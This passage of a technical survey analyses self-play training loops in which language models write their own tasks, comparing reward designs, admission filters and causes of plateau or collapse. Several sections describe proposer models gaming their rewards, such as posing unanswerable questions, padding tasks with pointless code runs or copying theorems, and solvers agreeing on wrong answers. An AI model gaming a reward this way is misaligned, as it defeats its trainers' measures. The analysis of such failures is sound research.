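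The tool term can change which task earns the proposer more reward. Suppose the uncertainty term has a weight of 1. A task on which five of ten answers agree, with no code run, earns 1.0. A task on which seven answers agree earns 0.6 from the uncertainty term, but if the solver runs code four times, this task earns more in total when each run adds more than 0.1. The reward counts code runs without testing whether they were necessary, so the cap of four is the main protection against tasks that prompt pointless code.

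As in R-Zero, the solver then trains on pseudo-labeled tasks from a fixed proposer. It uses only tasks on which 30% to 80% of the answers agree. When agreement is low, the update reduces the advantage to limit the damage from wrong labels, and loosens the clipping rule so that unlikely lines of reasoning can gain probability faster. Running code makes the arithmetic more reliable, but a consistent misreading of the problem can still make the majority answer wrong.

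After three rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 58.2 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.2 before training. The 18% improvement reported in the abstract is relative to the starting score. The untrained model already scored 53.2 when it could run Python, so the tool alone added 4.0 of the 9.0 points and training added 5.0. For the 4-billion-parameter model, access to Python added 1.6 points and training added 8.3, for a final score of 52.5.

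The tasks got harder. The solver from the first round passed 64% of that round's tasks but only 51% of the third round's, and the average number of code runs per task rose from 1.65 to 2.60. The rise in code runs is weaker evidence of difficulty, because the proposer got more reward for tasks with more runs.

Removing parts of Agent0's method gave puzzling results. Without proposer training, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 46.8, and without the tool reward it averaged 48.7, both below the 53.2 it scored with Python and no training. If these figures are right, a poor curriculum was considerably worse than none. In R-Zero, however, leaving the proposer untrained made little difference for a model of the same size, so it is risky to treat Agent0's 11-point drop as the value of a trained proposer.

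### Questions built backward from an answer

Self-generated training for search agents can avoid majority votes by starting with the answer and working backward to a question. In *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), one model acts as both proposer and solver. As the proposer, it receives an answer, such as a person's name, searches a copy of Wikipedia for facts about it, and writes a question that leads to it indirectly. As the solver, it sees only the question and has to run its own searches to find the answer.

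The proposer could cheat by writing a question that has nothing to do with the answer. Simple rules first remove questions that contain the answer, are too short or were written without a search. Then a model tries to answer the question using only the documents that the proposer found. If its answer matches the original, the question is used for training.

The solver makes five attempts at each admitted question, and the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate. An admitted question that the solver never answers correctly therefore earns the maximum reward, while in Absolute Zero it would earn nothing. The document check is essential because nothing else in the reward discourages unanswerable questions.

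The proposer can still exploit a gap between the check and the real task. If it has found five biographies, it can ask, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" Anyone reading those five documents can answer, but the question makes no sense to a solver with the whole encyclopedia to search. Lu and colleagues therefore mix in unrelated documents, which may include someone born earlier. They compared several settings with a 7-billion-parameter model:

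| Check on the question | Simpler questions | Questions needing several facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Proposer's documents only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

The check clearly helped on simpler questions. On harder ones, using one unrelated document gave a score of 36.9, lower than using none or four, so the best number of unrelated documents is uncertain.

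Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on seven question-answering benchmarks from 22.3 to 48.7. Much of that gain probably came from learning to follow instructions and use the search tool. The instruction-tuned version started at 41.5 and reached a similar final score, 49.5. Gains were smaller for agents that were already good at searching. Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on search, rose from 53.9 to 55.7, and a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 55.1 to 58.5.

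People supplied more than the encyclopedia, despite the phrase "without supervision" in the paper's title. The 50,000 starting answers came from public training sets, including those of two of the seven test benchmarks. The model therefore practiced on the kinds of answers common in the benchmarks, even though it never saw the original questions. By default, the document check also used a separate 32-billion-parameter model, larger than most of the models being trained.

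*SearchMaster* (2026) also objects that a fixed list of answers limits which questions the proposer can explore. It adds that the solver's success rate is a coarse measure of difficulty, because it doesn't distinguish questions that require a real search from those that need only a quick lookup.

Self-play SWE-RL, from late 2025, also works backward from a known solution, but for software repair. One role plants bugs in a program and the other fixes them. Because the program worked before the bug was planted, a fix must exist, and tests that fail only when the bug is present can check it. Test quality therefore matters as much as it did in SWE-Gym. Planted bugs may also differ from the mistakes programmers make.

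### Exploring first and naming the task afterward

In Self-Challenging Agents, the proposer explores to gather facts and then invents a task. The system in *CuES* (Mai, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) instead explores without a goal and later looks through its own actions for sequences that would make sensible tasks. Such a task is likely to be feasible because the system has already done something very close to it.

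An explorer agent starts with a description of the environment and a list of its main concepts, such as the available tools. It favors actions that it hasn't tried in the current situation, and a memory of earlier attempts helps it avoid repetition. A second agent reads the record of its actions in stretches of up to 30 steps and looks for useful sequences. In AppWorld, a collection of simulated phone and web apps, one sequence was logging in to a music service, listing genres, filtering the artists and following some of them. The second agent then writes a goal for the sequence in ordinary language and keeps the actions as a guideline.

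Another agent then carries out each task from its guideline, and a judge decides whether the agent reached the goal. In the standard setting, about 62% of candidate tasks passed in AppWorld but only 17% in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. So a sequence of actions that worked once may still make a poor task, perhaps because the written goal doesn't match what happened.

The last step controls difficulty. The system rewrites each accepted goal several times, adding more hints from the guideline each time, so a beginner can practice a version that names most of the steps it would otherwise have to find. The system produces these versions in advance and doesn't select them by the solver's current pass rate.

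Mai and colleagues used the resulting tasks to train Qwen2.5-14B with reinforcement learning:

| Environment | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 14.3% | 45.2% |
| WebShop | 23.7% | 64.1% |
| BFCL v3, multi-turn | 31.5% | 44.2% |
| Average | 23.2% | 51.2% |

The third environment, from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, tests tool calls over several turns of conversation. The trained agent matched or beat several much larger models in this environment and in WebShop, but those models had not practiced in either one. The results support the claim that exploration can produce useful tasks, but they don't establish that such tasks can replace human-written ones, because there was no comparison with the same 14-billion-parameter model trained on human-written tasks.

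This is also a weaker form of self-improvement than in the other systems, because a separate commercial model, Qwen-Plus, generated the tasks and the agent in training had no part in choosing them.

### Writing the whole environment

All of these methods need an existing environment, and building one for each new skill takes a lot of work. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have the model write the environment as a Python program with two main functions. `reset()` sets up a new episode and returns the agent's first view of it. `step()` takes an action, updates the hidden state, and returns a new view, a reward and whether the episode has ended.

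A simple example is a word-guessing game in which the program picks a secret five-letter word and allows six guesses. After each guess, it reports which letters are correct, and it gives a reward of 1 if the agent finds the word. To train tool use, the model writes a set of simulated tools, a database that the tools can change, and three to five customer requests that arrive one at a time. Each request has its own check, and the agent succeeds only if it completes them all.

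The designer, as the proposer is called here, also writes a hint for each environment. The solver plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The difference in average reward estimates regret, the quantity that rewarded the maze generator in PAIRED:

$$r_D(e) = \bar r(e \mid \text{hint}) - \bar r(e)$$

Here the agent with the hint replaces PAIRED's second agent. In one generated game about an audio signal, the hint raised the average reward from 0.30 to 0.65, so the regret was 0.35. Regret is zero for a broken environment, which gives no reward with or without the hint, and for an environment that the agent has already mastered.

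Regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on the solver's success rate without the hint, and is highest when that rate is between 40% and 60%. An environment that the solver never solves alone but always solves with the hint has the greatest possible regret, but it loses some of the second component. The reward therefore mainly favors environments with intermediate pass rates, and regret helps rank the environments within that range.

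Two other inputs keep the designer from repeating itself. Each new environment starts from a passage in a collection of 15,000 human-written documents, and the designer also receives earlier environments that had high regret. Without the documents, it once wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row.

The model writes its own checks, so mistakes in them could corrupt the reward just as they do in a generated task. Liu and colleagues run each tool environment from several random starting points and test every success condition. They also ask a language model whether some tool can satisfy each condition. These tests catch broken programs, but they can't guarantee that a program's reward matches the written request.

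The 30-billion-parameter model improved on all three tool-use benchmarks. Its score rose from 49.0 to 54.7 on BFCL v4, from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, another test of multi-step tool use. The gains were largest where the benchmark resembled the generated environments. The scores of rival systems come from their own papers, which used different data and training budgets. One rival of the same size, AgentScaler, reported 61.8 on τ²-bench, well above SPADE's 52.6.

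The better-controlled comparisons involve generated games and eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning. The 30-billion-parameter model averaged 50.2 before training and 58.3 after training with SPADE. It averaged 53.0 after training on RLVE, a fixed library of hand-built environments with adjustable difficulty. SPADE's lead over RLVE was under 2 points for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These experiments suggest that a changing set of environments helps with reasoning. No comparable experiment tested a fixed set of environments for tool use.

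### The systems side by side

The table omits Self-play SWE-RL because its result would need the same kind of breakdown as the others. The results come from different benchmarks and starting models, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| System | Who writes the task | What verifies an attempt | What sets difficulty | What people still supply | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Challenging Agents, Zhou and colleagues | The model, after exploring with tools | A program that the model wrote and tested | Failure cases that must fail; no adjustment to the solver | Environments, tools and an example task | Llama-3.1-8B: 12.0% → 23.5% |
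| Agent0, Xia and colleagues | A trained copy of the base model | A vote among the solver's answers | Solver disagreement and use of code | A Python interpreter and prompts | Qwen3-8B-Base: 49.2 → 58.2, or 53.2 → 58.2 with Python from the start |
| Search self-play, Lu and colleagues | The model, working back from an answer | A match with that answer, as judged by a language model | The solver's failure rate | 50,000 answers and an encyclopedia | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: 41.5 → 49.5 |
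| CuES, Mai and colleagues | A separate commercial model | A judge with a list of working actions | Hints in the instruction | Environments and descriptions of them | Qwen2.5-14B: 23.2% → 51.2% |
| SPADE, Liu and colleagues | The model, which also writes the environment | Code inside the environment | Success rate and the effect of a hint | Documents, skill categories and validation rules | Qwen3-30B on tool use: 53.3 → 61.1 |

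### Whether the proposer needs to learn

Training the proposer takes more compute and adds another source of instability, and the evidence for it is mixed. Self-Challenging Agents got its doubled score with a fixed proposer, and Absolute Zero kept most of its gain without training the proposer.

Search self-play gives the clearest case for training the proposer. With a fixed proposer, the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model's score rose only from 41.5 to 44.2, but it reached 49.5 when the proposer and solver both learned. The solver's success rate on the fixed proposer's questions quickly approached 90%, and its scores on two held-out benchmarks rose and then fell. If every question had a 90% pass rate, the solver would succeed on all five attempts in a group for about 59% of questions. A trained proposer kept finding questions that the solver sometimes missed.

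Training only the proposer left the average at 41.7, although the shared model got better at simpler questions. Learning to search for material as a proposer may have helped it search as a solver. Better questions may therefore not explain all of the benefit of joint training, because the proposer's updates also change the solver.

The *SPADE* experiments with games show a larger effect but change more than one thing at a time. When Liu and colleagues removed both the designer's training and its memory of earlier environments, the model's average score on eight benchmarks fell to 40.5, almost 10 points below its score before any training. Removing only the memory left it at 53.2. Training on a fixed set of environments generated by GPT-5.5, a much stronger commercial model, gave 53.0. That set was also made in advance and without a memory, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of adaptation.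 The team also chose the best checkpoint of each version by its average on the same benchmarks, which may inflate all of the scores.

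## Why do self-generated curricula stall or collapse?

A training loop that writes its own tasks can fail in three ways. It can plateau, where the solver's accuracy levels off because the tasks no longer contain anything it can learn from. It can lose variety, where the proposer keeps rewording questions that all require the same few skills. It can also collapse, where real accuracy falls and stays low, often while the training reward remains high. Collapse typically happens when a solver learns to give the same wrong answers consistently. R-Zero's scores fell after its third round, by which time its pseudo-labels had become much less accurate, and it probably had more than one of these problems. They need different remedies. For example, fresh source material can end a plateau, but it won't help a solver that is rewarded for wrong answers.

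### Seven runs with and without a filter

The most direct experiment on collapse comes from Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to predict the output of short Python programs that it had written itself. This is the deduction task from Absolute Zero, and again one model played both roles. They varied three parts of the loop:

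- The solver's reward. In one version, an answer earns 1 if it matches Python's output and 0 otherwise. In the self-agreement version, it earns the share of the group's 16 answers that are identical to it, so an answer that appears ten times earns 10/16.
- The proposer's reward. This is 1 minus the solver's accuracy over eight attempts. One version measures accuracy against Python's output, and the other against the output that the proposer claimed its program would give.
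- The admission filter. When it is on, a task enters training only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. When it is off, every task that the software can parse enters training.

The table shows accuracy after training on new problems in Python and in a simpler language described below. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the simpler language.

| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Filter | Python | Simpler language |
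|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Self-agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Self-agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run with the filter learned and every run without it collapsed. Without the filter, the model also got worse at working out a program's input from its output and at writing code, so the damage extended beyond the task it had practiced. With the filter, replacing true answers with self-agreement in both rewards cost only 4 percentage points. (The experiment left out an eighth combination, in which the proposer uses claimed outputs, the solver uses true ones and the filter is on.)

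### How a solver comes to agree with itself

Suppose ten of the solver's 16 answers to a task are 7 and the other six are 9. Under the self-agreement reward, each 7 gets a reward of 0.625 and each 9 gets 0.375. GRPO then gives the 7s an advantage of about +0.77 and the 9s about −1.29, even if the correct answer is 9. After enough updates, all 16 answers are 7. Every answer then gets the maximum reward of 1 and every advantage is zero, so the reward can no longer push the solver toward the correct answer. Only the KL penalty still affects the updates, and its weight in these runs was just 0.01.

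Pu and colleagues tracked this process by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its self-agreement reward. In both self-agreement runs without the filter, the gap reached about 1.0, its maximum, within roughly 200 steps, which means the solver's answers agreed with each other almost perfectly but were almost always wrong. With the filter on, the gap stayed small.

The filter probably helps because it ensures that every program has one definite output. Attempts that trace such a program correctly will agree, while incorrect attempts are more likely to differ from one another. A program that crashes has no correct output, so attempts can agree only through a shared habit, such as giving a stock answer. That habit can then spread to programs that do have a correct output.

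Solvers rewarded for true answers failed for a different reason. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on chance or display details. For example, Python can list the words in a set in a different order each time a program starts, so a solver can trace such a program perfectly and still get a reward of 0. Pu and colleagues conclude that the reward became uninformative. That would explain why these solvers stopped learning, but it doesn't fully explain why their accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero. The unfiltered tasks probably also rewarded bad habits.

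### A language without ambiguous programs

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small programming language of their own, which the base model had never seen. The language has 15 operators and two whole-number variables. A program might return $x - y$ if $x$ is larger than $y$, and $x + y$ otherwise. Every valid program returns exactly one whole number. The filter rejects programs that fail on some inputs, such as by dividing by zero.

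The self-agreement solvers got worse here too when the filter was off, so quirks of Python cannot be the whole cause. The solvers rewarded for true answers stayed near their starting accuracy. Pu and colleagues say the language replaces the filter for these solvers because it rules out ambiguous outputs. But these solvers didn't clearly learn anything without the filter, so the language at most kept them stable. On a test of 150 problems, the falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are convincing, but the gains with the filter on amount to only about 11 to 15 problems.

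### When access to true answers speeds up collapse

In Python without the filter, the self-agreement solver collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer's reward used true outputs than when it used claimed ones. One might expect a proposer with access to true answers to protect a solver that lacks them, and Pu and colleagues call this result the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a proposer with true answers writes cleaner, more regular programs, so the solver can reach a consensus sooner. The solver's reward does not require that consensus to be correct.

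The evidence for the paradox is thin. It comes from one pair of Python runs that both ended near zero, and the paper reports no repeats with other random seeds. In the simpler language, the run that used true answers in the proposer's reward ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs. The runs do show that true answers in the proposer's reward cannot replace a filter, since the same pair of rewards reached 0.67 with the filter on.

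### Letting some broken tasks through

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested imperfect ones. They let each program that failed the check into training with a fixed probability, called the leak rate. They ran the version with claimed outputs and self-agreement at seven leak rates from 0 to 1. The leak rate differs from the share of bad tasks in training. If half of all proposals fail the check, a leak rate of 20% makes about 17% of the admitted tasks bad.

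As the leak rate rose, training measures deteriorated well before test accuracy did. At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between self-agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new output-prediction problems barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. That accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak rate but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

This failure wasn't visible in the model's average score across several kinds of problem, which was 0.329 at the 40% leak rate, slightly above its starting score of 0.313. Someone watching only that average would have thought the model wasn't improving, when it had lost the skill it was practicing. The failure can be detected earlier from the gap in the training measures, but calculating that gap requires true answers, which a system like R-Zero doesn't have.

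Pu and colleagues cite theory predicting that, on a fixed set of tasks, training makes a model worse only when the verifier is worse than chance. A filter with a 40% leak rate is far better than chance. They suspect that the loop amplifies errors, because bad tasks change the model and the changed model writes more bad tasks.

The exact thresholds are uncertain. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then set the leak rate to 5%. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 when the filter stayed strict throughout. The run with a 5% leak from the start had ended at 0.668. Either a late leak does more harm than an early one, or similar runs can end very differently.

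### The plateau that remains

A strict filter prevents collapse but doesn't guarantee continued progress. In the run with true answers for both roles, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps while new problems kept arriving. It then improved more slowly by practicing stored problems and stopped improving after about step 440. By the end of the run with no leak, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered training. Pu and colleagues attribute this shortage mainly to tasks of unsuitable difficulty rather than to broken programs, and loosening the filter did not relieve it.

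*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the ICML machine learning conference, offers a general account of such plateaus. It starts from the objection that if a model writes the questions, the answers and the feedback, all the information comes from its own weights, and processing a fixed source cannot add information in the usual mathematical sense.

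They reply that processing can still make information easier to learn. A computer can quickly multiply two large primes, but recovering them from the product is hard. A proposer can therefore create a problem whose answer it knows and the solver does not. Absolute Zero does something similar when it runs a program forward and asks the solver to recover the input from the output. By practicing these problems, a solver with limited computing power can learn patterns it could not use before.

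To measure this, they look for the model that gives the shortest total description of the data:

$$P^\star = \arg\min_P \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

Here $X$ is the training data, $|P|$ is the length of the description of the model $P$, and the second term is the information still missing after the model has made its predictions. The search covers only models within a set limit on size and computing time. The length $|P^\star|$, called epiplexity, is the measure of learnable information. It is low for a page of identical digits, which a very short model can describe, and for random digits, which no model can predict. It is high for data with a complicated pattern that the learner can absorb.

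In practice, they estimate it by training a model on the data and adding up how much its predictions improve. If the model gives a word fragment a probability of 1/8 when it first sees the fragment and 1/2 at the end of training, that fragment adds $\log_2 8 - \log_2 2 = 2$ bits. Fragments that the model already predicted well, or never learns to predict, add almost nothing.

One claim is that self-play keeps improving a model only while the learnable information in its tasks grows from one round to the next. On this view, difficulty is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from a task, because a harder question may just be longer or noisier. Slides from a conference talk on this work describe self-play loops as closer to automatic curriculum learning than to a true contest between two players.

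In the first of two small experiments that accompany the argument, models of different sizes learned from Absolute Zero puzzles that three other models had written. Puzzles whose answer is a program contained much more learnable information than those whose answer is an input or output. The amount of learnable information also rose and then fell as the learner got larger, so the same puzzles can be much more informative for one model than for another.

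In the second experiment, Liu, Qi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the Absolute Zero method and measured the learnable information in its new puzzles during training. This fluctuated widely and did not rise steadily. They also report that the solver declined and the puzzles became repetitive.

This fits their account but is a weak test of it. One loop in which learnable information failed to grow cannot show that growth is necessary, and showing that growth keeps a model improving would require a loop with steady growth. They concede that some learnable patterns are useless for the task, so the measure cannot replace accuracy. They recommend keeping the proposer and verifier in step with the solver, expanding the model's capacity as it learns, and letting it look for outside information, but they test none of these.

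### Questions that differ only in wording

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines how R-Zero can lose variety even though it penalizes similar wording within a batch. The proposer can avoid the penalty by reusing a question from an earlier round or by changing the story. For example, one question might ask how many of 20 chickens and rabbits are rabbits if they have 56 legs, and another might ask how many of 20 motorcycles and cars are cars if they have 56 wheels. The questions share few words but use the same two equations. During R-Zero's training, the penalty fell while questions increasingly repeated the same skills, both within and between rounds.

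Longer questions can also inflate a measure of how varied the wording is. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of two-word sequences in R-Zero's questions. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then rose again, but only as the questions became much longer, and longer questions naturally contain more distinct word pairs. The later questions were also harder for another model, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to length rather than to deeper reasoning.

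R-Diverse compares skills instead. A separate code model turns each question into a short Python program and replaces names such as "rabbits" with neutral variables. An encoder then converts the program into a vector, so the software can measure how similar two solution methods are. A memory stores these vectors from all earlier rounds. If $m$ is a new question's highest similarity to any stored question and $a$ is its average similarity to all of them, the penalty is

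$$0.5\max(0,\ m - 0.5) + 0.5\max(0,\ a - 0.25)$$

A question with $m = 0.9$ and $a = 0.35$ loses 0.25, half of the 0.5 the proposer can earn for ideal difficulty. The solver also gets 30% of its training questions from the memory, so that it retains older skills.

R-Diverse raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 50.7 in three rounds and 52.6 in five. R-Zero reached 49.1 with the same model in three rounds. With an 8-billion-parameter model, R-Diverse scored 55.4 after three rounds and 56.5 after five.

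For the smaller model, more than half of the improvement in the last two rounds came from two sets of 30 competition problems, and the average on three general reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.5 to 31.4. R-Diverse therefore seems to have postponed the plateau in mathematics, but there is little sign that it did so for general reasoning.

### Bringing in outside material

Yu and colleagues add a small amount of human data to R-Zero's loop. They take about 2,300 or 11,600 examples (1% or 5%) from WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. They show the proposer up to five of these examples before it writes a question. The solver trains on examples of intermediate difficulty, selected from both the human and the generated ones.

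The table gives average scores on nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| With 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| With 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, trained on the full human set | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model matched General-Reasoner with a twentieth of the human data, but the smaller one remained 3.6 points behind. Question length and variety stayed stable during training, which supports the idea that human examples keep the proposer from drifting into long, repetitive questions. But 11,600 examples is still more than some of the human-made training sets that earlier self-play systems used for comparison. The comparisons include no model trained only on those examples, so it is unclear how much the generated questions added.

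Documents can provide outside information without ready-made questions. In Meta's *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question. It takes the answer from the text, so the answer doesn't depend on a vote. The solver sees the question but not the passage, so the proposer has information that the solver may lack, even though one model plays both roles.

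The proposer earns the maximum reward of 1 when the solver succeeds in half of its eight attempts. It earns 0.37 for one success, about 0.04 for none, and −0.1 for a badly formatted question. The low reward for unsolved questions is the method's only check on whether the proposer read the passage correctly.

*SPICE* raised average scores on mathematics and general reasoning for all four of its base models, and beat self-play without documents on each. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 35.8 to 44.9, and OctoThinker-8B from 20.5 to 32.4. Liu, Jin and colleagues also tested later versions of each role against an early version of the other. The early solver's pass rate fell from 55% to 35% as the proposer learned to write harder questions, while later solvers raised the pass rate on the early proposer's questions from 55% to 85%. So both roles improved, at least over the 640 training steps. Faulty questions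 could also lower the pass rate, but they would be a less likely explanation for the solver's gains on outside benchmarks.

It is hard to say which kind of outside material works better. Yu and colleagues list *SPICE* at 51.4 for the smaller Qwen model, slightly above their own best result, and at 55.4 for the larger, slightly below their best. But they copied those scores from the *SPICE* paper instead of rerunning the method. Liu, Qi and colleagues expect any fixed collection of documents to run out eventually, and want the proposer to search for material that targets the solver's current weaknesses.

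### Rewarding better questions

Another approach is to change the proposer's reward. In R-Zero, the proposer gets no reward for a question that the solver always answers the same way, even if the answer is wrong. For instance, the solver might always answer 15 when asked how many whole numbers there are from 10 to 25, while a different model correctly answers 16.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) adds a reward for disagreement among three solvers. Two are copies of the same Qwen model with different amounts of randomness, and the third is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each solver answers ten times, and the reward depends on their most common answers. It is 0 if all three agree, 0.58 if one differs and 1 if all three differ. This reward counts half as much as the usual reward for uncertainty.

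If both copies of Qwen answer 15 and Llama answers 16, the proposer now gets some reward for the question. The disagreement can reveal a mistake that the two Qwen copies share, but the pseudo-label still comes from a majority vote, so it may still be 15 even if that answer is wrong.

On three sets of competition mathematics problems, the average score rose from 44.35 with ordinary R-Zero to 45.69 with the new model, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 89.99% to 89.39%. The new model appears to have had an extra round of training, which could account for some of the small gain in competition mathematics. Selvendran and Zhang tested the reward for only one round and say that its effect on collapse over several rounds is unknown.

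*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a task according to the direction in which it would move the solver. Two puzzles can both have a 50% pass rate and still teach different things. For each puzzle with a checked solution, the software calculates the gradient, which tells it how a small training step would change each of the model's weights. It does the same for a set of reference problems that represent the desired skill. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, $g(x)$ for the puzzle and $g_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference set:

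$$r(x) = \frac{\langle g(x),\, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

The reward is close to 1 if training on the puzzle would also improve the model on the reference problems, near 0 if it would make little difference, and negative if it would make the model worse. Puzzles that the solver always or never solves don't get this reward.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on Absolute Zero's programming puzzles, with 32 human-made mathematics problems as the reference set. Over three random seeds, average accuracy was 58.4% in coding and 50.4% in mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for Absolute Zero's own reward. The mathematics result varied by almost 3 points between seeds, about as much as the gain. Because calculating gradients takes time, the lead shrank to 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics when both methods used the same 69 GPU-hours.

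Training the proposer with Absolute Zero's reward did no better in mathematics than leaving it untrained, which scored 48.0% in a single run. Difficulty alone may therefore be a weak basis for training a proposer. This is consistent with the small benefit Zhao and colleagues found from training theirs.

A second experiment shows how this reward can go wrong even when every task is valid. The model had to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the solver's proof served as the reference. The proposer could then easily get a high reward by copying the theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were close copies. In a check of one round, 77.5% were identical to the original apart from their names.

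Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept close copies below 0.5% in later rounds. After 150 rounds, this version had proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 for the version with a difficulty reward. It reached 2,010 with 40% fewer GPU-hours. That difference is large for a 21-theorem lead because progress was slow by then, and proving even a few more theorems took many rounds. Each method was run only once.

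### Does admission matter more than reward?

Pu and colleagues argue that admission determines whether self-play is stable, and that researchers have put too much effort into correcting rewards. In their Python runs, turning off the admission filter lowered performance by more than 60 points, while changing the rewards with the filter on lowered it by at most 4.

However, they tested only two rewards for each role and none of the corrections they criticize, such as penalties for overconfidence. Their proposer's reward is also highest when the solver is never right, so without a filter it may encourage broken programs. Absolute Zero gives a reward of −1 for an invalid puzzle, and a similar penalty might have prevented some of the damage. The runs therefore don't rule out that a better reward would keep an unfiltered loop stable.

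The paper's results in the simpler language, which rules out ambiguous programs, also show that reward matters. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for true answers ended at 0.50 and 0.58, while those rewarded for agreement ended at 0.38 and 0.18. In this language, rewarding true answers was enough to prevent collapse.

In the Lean experiment, checking worked but the tasks were still poor. The checker verified every proof, so the solver never learned from a false one, but most of the proposer's theorems were copies until its reward changed. A validity filter can keep wrong answers out of training, but selecting among valid tasks depends on the proposer's reward or on a further filter for difficulty or novelty. Where a reliable check exists, it makes sense to filter out invalid tasks first, because selecting well among valid tasks can't make up for a training set full of broken ones.

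This advice is harder to apply outside code and formal proofs. R-Zero filters its questions by how far the solver's answers agree, so a confident error shared across answers can affect both which questions are admitted and the reward. The main experiment also used only one 4-billion-parameter model, which predicts the output of short programs. Running a program twice is an accurate test that takes little compute. On a live website, the page may change between two attempts, so a good task could fail this test. Unclear instructions, like those that passed validation in Self-Challenging Agents, could pass it every time.

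## How can many small training steps add up to a large change in behavior?

A curriculum that neither stalls nor collapses can greatly change an agent's behavior, even if each update changes it only slightly. Intermediate tasks can prepare the agent for a task that it would almost never complete by chance. If each phase's change is measured from the end of the previous phase, limiting the change in each phase does not limit the total change.

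### Reaching a one-in-a-million task

Suppose a task requires six sub-skills, and the agent succeeds at each of them 10% of the time. If the sub-skills are independent, the agent completes the whole task in $0.1^6$ of its attempts, or one in a million. With 16 rollouts per group, only about one group in 62,500 would contain a success, so GRPO would almost never have a success to reinforce.

Now suppose a curriculum starts with tasks that need only the first sub-skill and adds the next one each time the agent performs the newest sub-skill correctly 90% of the time. At the start of each stage, the agent performs the earlier sub-skills at 90% and the new one at 10%. The six stages therefore start with pass rates of 10%, 9%, 8.1%, 7.3%, 6.6% and 5.9%. At the start of the last stage, 62% of the groups still contain at least one success. After that stage, the agent completes the whole task in $0.9^6$,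 or about 53%, of its attempts.

This illustration depends on three assumptions. The first is that the sub-skills are independent. If an agent that gets one right usually gets the others right too, it will complete the whole task more often than once in a million attempts, and the curriculum will matter less. If learning one sub-skill makes another harder, the later stages will start below 6%.

The second assumption is that a verifier can check the intermediate tasks. A judge that mislabels one in five successes and one in five failures would approve about 24 of 100 attempts at the start of the last stage, and 19 of those 24 would be failures.

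The third assumption is that the agent forgets nothing. If every later stage lowered the success rate on each earlier sub-skill by 5 percentage points, the finished agent would succeed only 21% of the time.

### Why a limit on each phase may not limit the total

Suppose each phase of training may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most 0.02, measured over whole rollouts. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on behavior:

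$$\text{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}}$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one event, such as the agent canceling an order. Here the limit is $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, so no behavior can become more than 10 percentage points more or less common in one phase. *TMS* (2026) uses the same inequality to derive a limit on how much a model's score on a held-out benchmark can change. Its limit, $\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$, is twice as large as necessary and would give 20 percentage points here.

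If the reference policy stays fixed, the 10-point limit holds no matter how many phases follow. But if each phase uses the previous phase's policy as its reference, the limits add up. After ten phases they total 100 points, or a total variation distance of 1. That is the largest possible distance, so the combined limit no longer rules out any change in behavior.

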